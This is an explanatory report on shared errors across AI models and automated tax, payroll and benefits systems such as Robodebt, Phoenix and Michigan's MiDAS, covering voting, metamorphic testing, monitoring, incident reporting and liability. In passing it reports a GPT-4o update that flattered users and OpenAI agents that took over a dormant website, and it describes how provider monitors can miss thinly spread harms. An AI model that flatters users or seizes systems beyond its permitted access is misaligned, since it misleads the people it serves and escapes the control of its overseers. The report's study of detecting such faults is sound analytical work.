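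Measuring both models' errors against the same outcome pushes these correlations up. Suppose half the events happen and two people guess independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.84. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people's answers to these questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

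Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the truth as news came in. After accounting for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This result is weak evidence that people resisted the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to detect it reliably. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the models, because the users' combined forecasts were considerably more accurate. People with less forecasting experience may be easier to sway.

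### Copies of one model and models from different companies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs of the same model with runs of different models. It used four small open models that are now old (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and GLM-4). The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two runs of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten runs of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2.

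A user who switches companies may gain less than this comparison suggests, because two models from the same company already differ from each other. Among the nine AI judges that Kohli studied, pairs of OpenAI models and pairs of Meta models each had a correlation of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude.

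Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may bring only a small benefit. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, both will accept a false claim with probability

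p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap to expect from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula gives these results for two equally accurate models:

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The two correlations in the table were measured by Gorbett and colleagues, who found 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Their method reads a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another way of reading the internal activity, it was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).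 An operator who wants a second model to check the first may gain more from choosing an accurate model than from choosing one made by a different company.

Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because each model's answers are then consistent.

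### What voting gains

Voting can still help when failures overlap. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group decide its answer by majority vote. Single programs failed on an average of 387.44 of the million inputs, while groups failed on an average of 130.99. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

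Most of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounts for 218 of the 387.44. The circle mistake was harder to outvote. A simple explanation that fits the published totals is that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those 18 would then appear in 31% of the groups, and 31% of 419 is about 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

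*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. This was less than half the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

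Even so, no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Many of the twelve models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old by the time of the study, and none was among the largest available.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Fourteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o mini, wrote programs for three tasks. The researchers paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. This resembles an operator who runs two programs and sends every disagreement to a human. Pairing could improve reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources, but the gain depended on the task, the language and the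 settings.

Having different models vote on legal questions worked better than using a single model in one test and worse in another. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), a vote across different models got 91.9% right, compared with 87.2% for the best vote among runs of a single model, Llama 3.3. Some of that gain may have come from adding better models, not just different ones. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote still failed when too many of the others agreed on a wrong one.

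These results are compatible. A vote across different models tends to beat repeated runs of one model, or the average model in the group, but it may not beat the best one. An operator who already knows which model is best may therefore gain little by adding weaker ones.

The correlation between pairs is also not enough to predict how a vote will turn out. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, answer four questions, and compare two possible patterns of errors:

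| Question | Wrong in pattern A | Wrong in pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Z | X |
| 3 | Y and Z | Y |
| 4 | Nobody | Z |

In both patterns, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares one error, so every correlation is zero. But the majority is wrong on three questions in pattern A and only one in pattern B. That one is question 1, which all three models get wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could get it right.

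*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states this last point as a general limit. If there is a share β of questions that every model gets wrong, any scheme that returns one model's answer can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers and initially reported that all 67 had failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%.

A correction in September 2026 reduced the number of cases in which all 67 models failed from 17 to zero. According to *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the study's companion website, 16 of the 17 were grading errors and the other was a truncated answer. Some entries in the answer key, such as "x=5", were in a form that no response could match. The apparent joint failure of 67 models was a common-cause failure in the grading. On the corrected results, the best model got 98.8% of the questions right, so combining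 models could add at most 1.2 percentage points, and only if someone knew which model to trust on each question.

It may be possible to choose models that share fewer mistakes. Tieman and Markou measure the distance between two models by compressing their responses to the same open-ended prompts. If one response compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500 and the two together to 800, the distance is (800 − 400)/500, or 0.8. Responses that share more structure compress better together, so the distance between them is smaller. They then adjust for length and for how often each character appears. Among 38 models, those that were further apart tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen using this distance gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

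### Why the errors coincide

Some overlap arises simply because some cases are harder than others. Almeida and colleagues use a model of this by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular case. The chance that two such programs both fail, averaged over all cases, is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If programs failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be the product of their failure rates. Suppose programs never fail on 90% of cases, and each has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each program then fails 1% of the time, so independence predicts that two will fail together on 0.01% of cases. In fact they would fail together on 0.1%, ten times as often. The difference between the two figures is the variance, across cases, in the chance that a program fails. If two groups of programmers work in different ways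 and find different cases hard, the difference is instead the covariance between the two groups' chances of failure. When that covariance is negative, programs from the two groups fail together less often than independent ones would.

An ambiguous specification makes certain cases hard for everyone who reads it, as the Medicaid renewal rule seems to have done. Ron and colleagues attribute most of their programs' errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the errors on two conditions about angles, where the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle. Both give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so the two methods gave different answers in some borderline cases. The explanation is less convincing for the circle mistake, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question and the agents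 used the wrong formula to answer it.

When models from different companies make the same errors, the most common explanation is shared training data, which caused the identical rejections in the lending example from Cohen and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues also show in theory that retraining a model on the same data may fix an error caused by random choices during training, but will not help much if the data contains nothing relevant to the case.

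None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training large models on different data while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture share more wrong answers, but such models often also share training data. Spiro found that the models' errors across five subject areas resembled those of Metaculus users before ChatGPT was released, and suggests that the models inherited human biases. With only five areas, the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

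The effect of preference training, which favours answers that people or other models rate highly, is better established. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this training. The correlation between the errors of separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller version of a model called Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger version. Choosing words less randomly also raised the correlation, but they consider this a smaller influence.

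This experiment shows that preference training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently. Begin and colleagues compared only runs of the same model at this step, so the experiment does not show whether the training also makes one company's model repeat another's mistakes. Spiro proposes that companies might push their models toward the same errors by rewarding similar answers, but did not test this.

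The studies also seem to disagree on whether errors will become more alike as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlap less with other models' failures. Both findings can be true because strong models may rarely fail on the same question but still give the same wrong answer when they do. Neither study included models as capable as the best ones in TaxLab. DAPLab plans to release its cases and scoring programs, which would let other researchers check whether current models fail on the same returns.

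## How long errors lasted and what exposed them

Comparing two AI models does not expose a mistake that both make. Most of the errors in tax, payroll and benefits systems came to light in other ways, and at very different speeds:

| Case | First wrong result | First outside warning | Acknowledgement | End of the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | February 2016 | January 2016, before the launch | About the end of June 2016 | Not yet; replacement due by March 2031 | More than 233,000 late transactions in September 2025 |
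| Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016 | November 2019 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020; compensation until at least mid-2028 |
| Form 8863 | 14 February 2013 | February 2013 | By March 2013 | About 22 February 2013 | Refunds up to six weeks late |
| TurboTax in Oregon | Early 2024 | March 2024 | 25 April 2024 | After 25 April 2024 | Customers had three years to amend their returns |
| Medicaid renewals | April 2023 | August 2023 | September 2023 | Late 2023 or later, depending on the state | Coverage restored by January 2024 |
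| New Zealand holiday pay | About 2004 | By November 2015 | Varied by employer | Varied; new law starts in August 2028 | Still under way in 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 | None for past answers |
| Claude, 2025 | 5 August 2025 | August 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 18 September 2025 | None for past answers |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March 2026 | Early March 2026 | 7–23 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Usage limits reset on 23 April |

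The fault in GPT-4o took about three days to detect, and the one in Robodebt took more than four years. The dates are not strictly comparable, because some mark the day an operator recognised a fault internally and others the day it told the public. The AI cases also include only faults that the companies chose to explain. Those companies may have had other faults that took longer to find, or that nobody found.

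### Failing to see and failing to act

Errors lasted partly because nobody had noticed them and partly because operators did not act on warnings. Robodebt ran for about 17 months before the public criticism of December 2016 and for another 35 months afterwards. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews of recipients from early 2017 onwards, compared with about 247,000 earlier. If ministers had stopped the scheme when charities and newspapers explained the fault, nearly three quarters of the reviews would not have happened.

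With Medicaid, nearly all the delay came before the first warning. Once CMS asked states about the fault, they needed only about three weeks to confirm it. Phoenix's managers had warnings before anyone received a wrong paycheque. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’*, Gartner told them that the system might not pay people accurately or on time because it had not been fully tested.

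Better tests and monitoring would have shortened the Medicaid error, but they would have done much less to shorten Robodebt, because the government already had legal advice, complaints and tribunal rulings against the scheme. Ending it sooner would have taken someone outside the two departments with the power to stop it.

Other warnings are too vague to act on. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, soon after the first of its three changes, but initially could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

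### What exposes an error quickly

A check by the next system in the chain, such as the IRS's check of Form 8863, covers every case and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But it finds only the errors it tests for, and Oregon's checks missed TurboTax's error.

A person who knows the right amount can find errors that pass such checks. Freret had worked out his tax on paper, and Bradford could compare his Oregon return with the previous year's. Employees noticed on payday when Phoenix failed to pay them. But the operator also has to listen, and in the Robodebt example it did not listen to the warehouse worker.

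A regulator that deals with many operators can find an error that none of them recognises. CMS found one in Medicaid, and labour inspectors found one in holiday pay.

An operator can also look for errors by running the old and new systems side by side, as Gartner recommended for Phoenix. Staff only have to work out which system is right where the two disagree, so they do not need to know the right answers in advance.

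The comparison has to be large enough. If a fault affects a share f of all cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one employee in a thousand, a comparison of 500 randomly chosen paycheques has a 39% chance of including an affected one, and a comparison of 3,000 has a 95% chance. In practice the sample is rarely random. A pilot in a department without nurses will not expose errors in nurses' shift pay, however many employees it covers. A comparison over a single fortnight will probably miss faults that arise only when someone returns from parental leave or gets a retroactive raise.

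Running the program side by side with the department's old manual review could have exposed Robodebt. Officers could have picked 200 of the files for which the program calculated a debt and obtained the pay records themselves. At their usual pace of 20,000 files a year, this would have taken about half a week. For the warehouse worker, they would have found no debt, where the program calculated one of A$2,600. Someone would still have had to be willing to report the result.

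### What keeps an error hidden

Nobody has a reason to check a result that looks normal, such as a Medicaid removal that the state recorded as an unreturned form.

Small losses are also easy to overlook. A worker underpaid by NZ$5 a week is unlikely to add up a year of payslips, but 100,000 such workers would together lose NZ$26 million a year. Those who do complain may get their own money back without changing anything for the others, as happened with people who won tribunal cases over Robodebt.

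An operator that gains from an error has less reason to look for it. Phoenix cost the Canadian government money and left its own staff unpaid, and the pay department acknowledged a serious problem after about four months. Robodebt brought in money for the Australian government and lasted more than four years. The two cases differ in many other ways, but the Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt that it would have lost by correcting the error.

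### Counting complaints

A jump in complaints can reveal a fault even if staff handle each complaint separately. A sharp increase in complaints about Robodebt led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). A smaller fault can go unnoticed because it adds few complaints to the total.

Suppose a benefits agency normally receives 2,500 complaints a month, of which 100 concern a particular form. A fault in that form affects 12,000 people, and 0.5% of them complain, which adds 60 complaints. The agency investigates whenever complaints rise more than three standard deviations above average. If people complain independently and at a steady average rate, the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average.

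| | All complaints | Complaints about the form |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 2,500 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 10 |
| Rise needed for an alarm | 150 | 30 |
| Extra complaints from the fault | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of an alarm | about 4% | about 99% |
| Smallest fault likely to be noticed | 30,000 people | 6,000 people |

Counting complaints separately for each form will almost certainly reveal the fault, which the agency would almost certainly miss if it watched only the total. With 25 forms and 100 complaints about each, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two years, which is a minor drawback.

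Real complaints tend to come in bunches, because one news story or mass mailing can prompt many people to complain at once. If this doubled the standard deviation of the form's complaint count to 20, an alarm would require 60 extra complaints, and the agency would have only about an even chance of noticing the fault.

The agency also has to allow for changes in how many people use the form. If twice as many people filled it in, 200 complaints would be normal. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts of AI incidents combine how readily people report harm, how widely they use a system, and how often each use causes harm.

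An AI provider faces the same problem but has no forms to sort complaints by. The three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Counting complaints separately for sessions that had been idle for an hour would have helped isolate the storage fault, but Anthropic had no reason to count them that way until it understood the fault.

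### Testing without a known answer

Complaints arrive only after people have received wrong results. To test a program beforehand, a tester normally needs the correct result for each test case, and for taxes an expert may have to work it out from the law. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing one fact about a person and checking that the result changes as the law requires.

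For example, American tax law gives blind people a larger standard deduction. A tester may not know what refund a particular taxpayer should get, but knows that it must not be smaller if she is blind and nothing else about her is different. Let F(x) be the refund of taxpayer x, with a negative number if she owes money. If x is blind and y is identical but can see, then

F(x) ≥ F(y).

A single pair of taxpayers that breaks this rule is enough to show that the program is wrong.

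In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) used this method on four annual versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free program. They worked with tax experts to draw up 16 rules for the 2020 tax year, then adapted them to 2018, 2019 and 2021. Their tool generates pairs of taxpayers who differ only in the facts relevant to a rule and compares their refunds. If a pair breaks the rule badly, the tool searches for similar cases. If 90 variations of the same starting taxpayer pass in a row, that counts as very strong evidence that at least 95% of such variations would pass.

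The tool spent 15 minutes on each rule and usually tried tens of thousands of cases. The 2018 and 2019 versions broke none of the rules, but the 2020 version broke seven and the 2021 version six. The tool found the first violation of each broken rule within about 70 seconds, and usually in less than a tenth of a second.

Several of the faults were missing eligibility checks. For 2020, married couples filing jointly could not claim the earned income credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, if their income was above $56,844. The program let couples above that limit claim it in all 18,258 test cases. It also allowed most claims by married people filing separately, who were not eligible that year. The law changed in 2021 to let them claim, so the program then passed that test without any correction.

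A program can obey such rules and still be wrong. Suppose it taxes all income at 12% when the first $11,600 should be taxed at 10%. Someone with $20,000 gets a bill for $2,400 instead of $2,168, but people who earn more still pay more, so a simple test of that rule finds nothing. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, therefore compare rates of change. In one of their examples, the tax rate rises from 12% to 22% at an income of $40,525:

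| Change in income | Extra tax per extra dollar, correct program | Extra tax per extra dollar, flat 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 to $40,525 | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| $35,000 to $48,000 | about 18 cents | 12 cents |

The second figure should be higher than the first, so the flat-rate program fails.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues used both kinds of test on tax programs written by AI agents, and the agents then corrected the errors the tests found. The hardest of the six tasks concerned payments from retirement plans. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the worst of ten attempts at this task passed 72% of the checks without metamorphic tests, 83% with simple ones and 88% with comparisons of rates. Comparing rates used about four times as many tokens as working without metamorphic tests.

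A metamorphic test could also have exposed Robodebt. Under the Social Security Act, the warehouse worker's benefit depended on her income in the fortnights when she received it. Doubling her wage in the earlier fortnights, when she had a job and no benefit, should therefore not have changed her debt, but the program would have raised it from A$2,600 to A$5,850. A tester could have found this error without knowing that the correct debt was zero, but would have had to take the rule from the Act rather than the specification.

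The method is weak against errors that affect everyone equally. If a programmer enters a standard deduction that is $500 too low for all taxpayers, blind people will still get larger refunds than otherwise identical people who can see, so the method will not detect the error. It also would not have found the forms that were waiting at the Phoenix Pay Centre.

### Testing and releasing AI models

Metamorphic testing suits AI models because many of their answers have no official correct version. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool for such testing, collects 191 rules and implements 36 of them. It describes the method as underexplored for language models.

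A tester could check for flattery, for example, by presenting the same business plan as the user's own and as a stranger's. The model should rate both about equally. Because its answers vary, the tester would have to ask each question many times and compare the average ratings. This test might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but it would miss a model that praised everyone's plans too much.

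In a staged release, a provider gives a change to a few users before it reaches the rest. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase to some releases, in which volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback. In 2026 Anthropic promised to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it spreads further.

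In a staged release, the length of the wait matters as much as the number of users. The storage fault in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a short trial would have missed it even with many users. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o failed instead because users liked the flattery, and volunteers may like it too. A staged release will also miss harm that takes a long time to appear, such as a penalty that arrives a year after a user relied on bad tax advice.

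### Monitoring AI models in use

Some faults appear only when many people use a model. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024:

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
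| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Users were often the ones who found and reported invalid answers. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found that organisations discovered only 24 of 480 publicly recorded AI incidents from 2020 to 2026, or 5%, through their own monitoring, whereas Microsoft's monitors found about 62% of its AI incidents. Much of the difference probably arises because faults that a company finds and corrects quietly are unlikely to enter a public database.

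*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring that AI providers apply to conversations. Fast filters check prompts and answers for harmful or forbidden content, slower programs examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews look for patterns in stored logs. A polite, plausible and wrong answer about a tax credit would probably pass the filters. Making monitors more sensitive gives staff more alarms to check. Sidhu and colleagues warn that providers may be unable to detect some harms spread thinly over many people, and will learn of them only if those people report them.

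### Reporting AI incidents to regulators

Incident reports could give an AI regulator the kind of overview CMS had of the states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report should include any related patterns the provider has found, such as data on near misses.

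The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law is narrower and covers events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model. If a model gave 400,000 people a wrong answer about a tax credit and each lost $50, they would lose $20 million in total, but no one would suffer serious harm, and the provider might not have to report it. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such harm as an open problem.

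Even if providers reported such errors, a regulator would still have to compare the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. So two authorities could each learn of the same mistake in a different model and treat it as an isolated case. Financial rules go further by requiring firms to group their incidents and look for common causes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

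Reporting also depends on the provider, which usually sees a problem first and decides whether to pass it on. India's guidelines separate reports to a national AI incident database from penalties to encourage openness. Under South Korea's guidance for financial firms, concern that an incident may occur is enough reason to report. Reports can also come late. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how, in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident but would not say when.

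A duty to report would not have uncovered the Medicaid fault, because the states did not know they had it until CMS asked.

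## Who pays when a shared system is wrong

In most cases so far, people who had not chosen the software bore the first losses, and taxpayers or employers later took on much of the cost. In Queensland and Michigan, there were also attempts to make the suppliers pay.

| Case | Who lost first | Where the cost ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Federal employees | Canadian taxpayers, for repairs and damages |
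| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | Australian taxpayers, for interest and compensation |
| TurboTax in Oregon | Customers who overpaid | The same customers, unless they amended their returns |
| Medicaid renewals | People who lost coverage | Public budgets, for medical bills; patients, for missed treatment |
| New Zealand holiday pay | Employees | Employers, including the national health service |
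| Queensland Health payroll | Health workers | Queensland taxpayers |
| Michigan unemployment benefits | Claimants | Michigan taxpayers; two contractors settled for $180,000 |

Some of these losses were transfers that could be reversed. When an Oregon customer overpaid $700 in tax, the state had the $700 and could give it back. Robodebt's refunds were also the recipients' own money. But returning misdirected money doesn't cover the wages of the extra staff who corrected Phoenix's errors, or a borrower's late fees after a missing paycheque. The vendor rarely pays these additional costs.

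### Queensland's claim against IBM

In December 2007 the Australian state of Queensland hired IBM to provide shared pay and finance systems for its departments. Payroll for Queensland Health, the public health service, came first because the supplier of the old system would stop servicing it in mid-2008. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), written by a retired judge whom the state appointed to investigate, describes what followed.

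The contract set a delivery date of 31 July 2008. By October IBM had met none of the performance criteria. It had received about A$32 million of the A$98 million contract price and forecast that the full job would cost A$181 million. The state abandoned the plan for the other departments and kept IBM only for the health payroll.

The new system started on 14 March 2010, after ten aborted attempts. It paid thousands of health workers too little, too much or nothing. The state eventually got it working, but it needed about 1,000 employees to process data for each fortnight's pay and was expected to cost A$1.2 billion over eight years. Chesterman blames the attempt to impose a uniform solution on "a highly complicated and individualised agency". The same could fairly be said of Phoenix.

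After the launch, the state demanded that IBM explain why it should not terminate the contract. The two sides negotiated and, in September 2010, signed a supplemental agreement that released IBM from all "claims", which it defined broadly, according to *The Catastrophe*, a summary by the law firm Mills Oakley.

The state gave up its claims partly because it feared that IBM would sue it for breach of contract, according to iTnews' *QLD Govt feared IBM counterclaim in payroll dispute*. Officials also worried about being left with an unsupported system. A client in this position has little bargaining power because it needs the vendor to keep repairing the software that pays its staff. But Chesterman concluded that officials had not investigated enough and that ending IBM's services would not have risked a catastrophic collapse.

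In August 2013 Campbell Newman, who had become premier after a change of government, told the state parliament that the settlement was binding and left no way to seek damages for breach of contract (Newman 2013). That December the state sued IBM on a different ground, alleging that IBM had won the work over Accenture by misleading the state during the 2007 tender about what IBM could deliver.

IBM asked the Supreme Court of Queensland to decide first whether the release covered this claim. On 7 December 2015 Justice Glenn Martin ruled that it did. iTnews' *Judge throws Qld govt's case against IBM out of court* quotes him describing the payroll project as one of "a few spectacular fiascos" in Australian government services. But the ruling concerned the meaning of the 2010 agreement, and no court decided whether IBM had misled the state.

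In April 2016 the court formally dismissed the state's claim and ordered it to pay IBM's legal costs on the indemnity basis, according to Level Twenty Seven Chambers (2016), whose barristers represented IBM. This basis covers more of the winner's costs than usual. The state therefore paid for the failed system, its repair and both sides' legal costs.

Without the release, the state might have been able to pursue damages, according to the law firm Dundas Lawyers. Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* reports that the state paid IBM A$25.7 million for the health payroll, which was originally priced at A$6.2 million. A full refund would have covered about 2% of the A$1.2 billion cost.

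### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went into debt to the federal government after the 2008 financial crisis, and auditors found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency bought a computer system, MiDAS, to handle claims, reduce fraud and raise revenue (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). MiDAS began operating in October 2013.

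The agency's reviews and the later court opinions describe how a claimant could end up with a fraud finding:

1. An employer reported a worker's total wages for a quarter. The agency often spread them evenly over all thirteen weeks.
2. If this suggested that the worker had earned money in a week when she claimed benefits, MiDAS could flag her claim and send her a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If she did not return it, or chose certain answers, the program recorded that she had committed fraud.
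4. She had 30 days to appeal. After that the finding became final, and she owed the benefits back along with penalties.
5. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds, taking part of people's wages or refusing new benefits.

Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. As under Robodebt, averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 a week while on benefits. If the questionnaire goes to an old address, the program also issues a finding of fraud against her.

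The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told its director that the program was finding fraud too often. That November the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. The figure comes from a partial review in 2016, in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final count is in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers cases that nobody had appealed:

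| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 40,195 cases probably include those in the 2016 review. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. The investigators made a large difference, though they still let through many false findings. They may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% is not an exact measure of the effect of human review.

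A reversal meant that the agency no longer accused the person of fraud. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. That statement calls for some caution, because averaged quarterly wages are poor evidence of an overpayment as well as of fraud. In an interim review of cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals were due to averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

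### What Michigan and its contractors paid

The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but the refunds did not repair the other damage. Carr reports that people lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later.

Claimants sued the agency in a class action, *Bauserman*. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The judge called it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers were able to represent, but a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number who could claim. The public paid for the settlement, because the legislature had set the money aside in September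 2022, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

In a separate federal lawsuit, *Cahoo*, claimants also sued the contractors. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project, and FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS from its commercial software. The claimants relied on a civil rights law that lets people sue anyone who, acting with a state's authority, deprives them of property without a fair procedure. They did not need to show an injury or damaged property. The same law would not help an employee of a private company whose payroll software was wrong.

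In 2021 the contractors asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial. They argued that the agency had made all the final decisions. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* refused, because a jury could find that the harm was a foreseeable result of the contractors' work:

- **CSG** had helped write the specification, which required MiDAS to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had also recommended spreading earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures.
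- **FAST** had configured almost all of MiDAS and designed the templates for its letters. It had also promised that the system would comply with state and federal law.

FAST replied that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, at a time when no law prohibited automatic decisions. The judge rejected this defence because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a program is not a representative. FAST also argued that it had little control over the agency's policies. The judge found this argument more persuasive than CSG's, but left it for a jury to decide.

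No jury had heard *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) when it reached a federal appeals court. The trial judge had declined to let the claimants sue as a class, which left only four of them. In June 2023 the appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that their forms and procedures were unlawful as applied to these four people. Judges Sutton and Batchelder disagreed in part about the outcome. The claims against the contractors were still pending.

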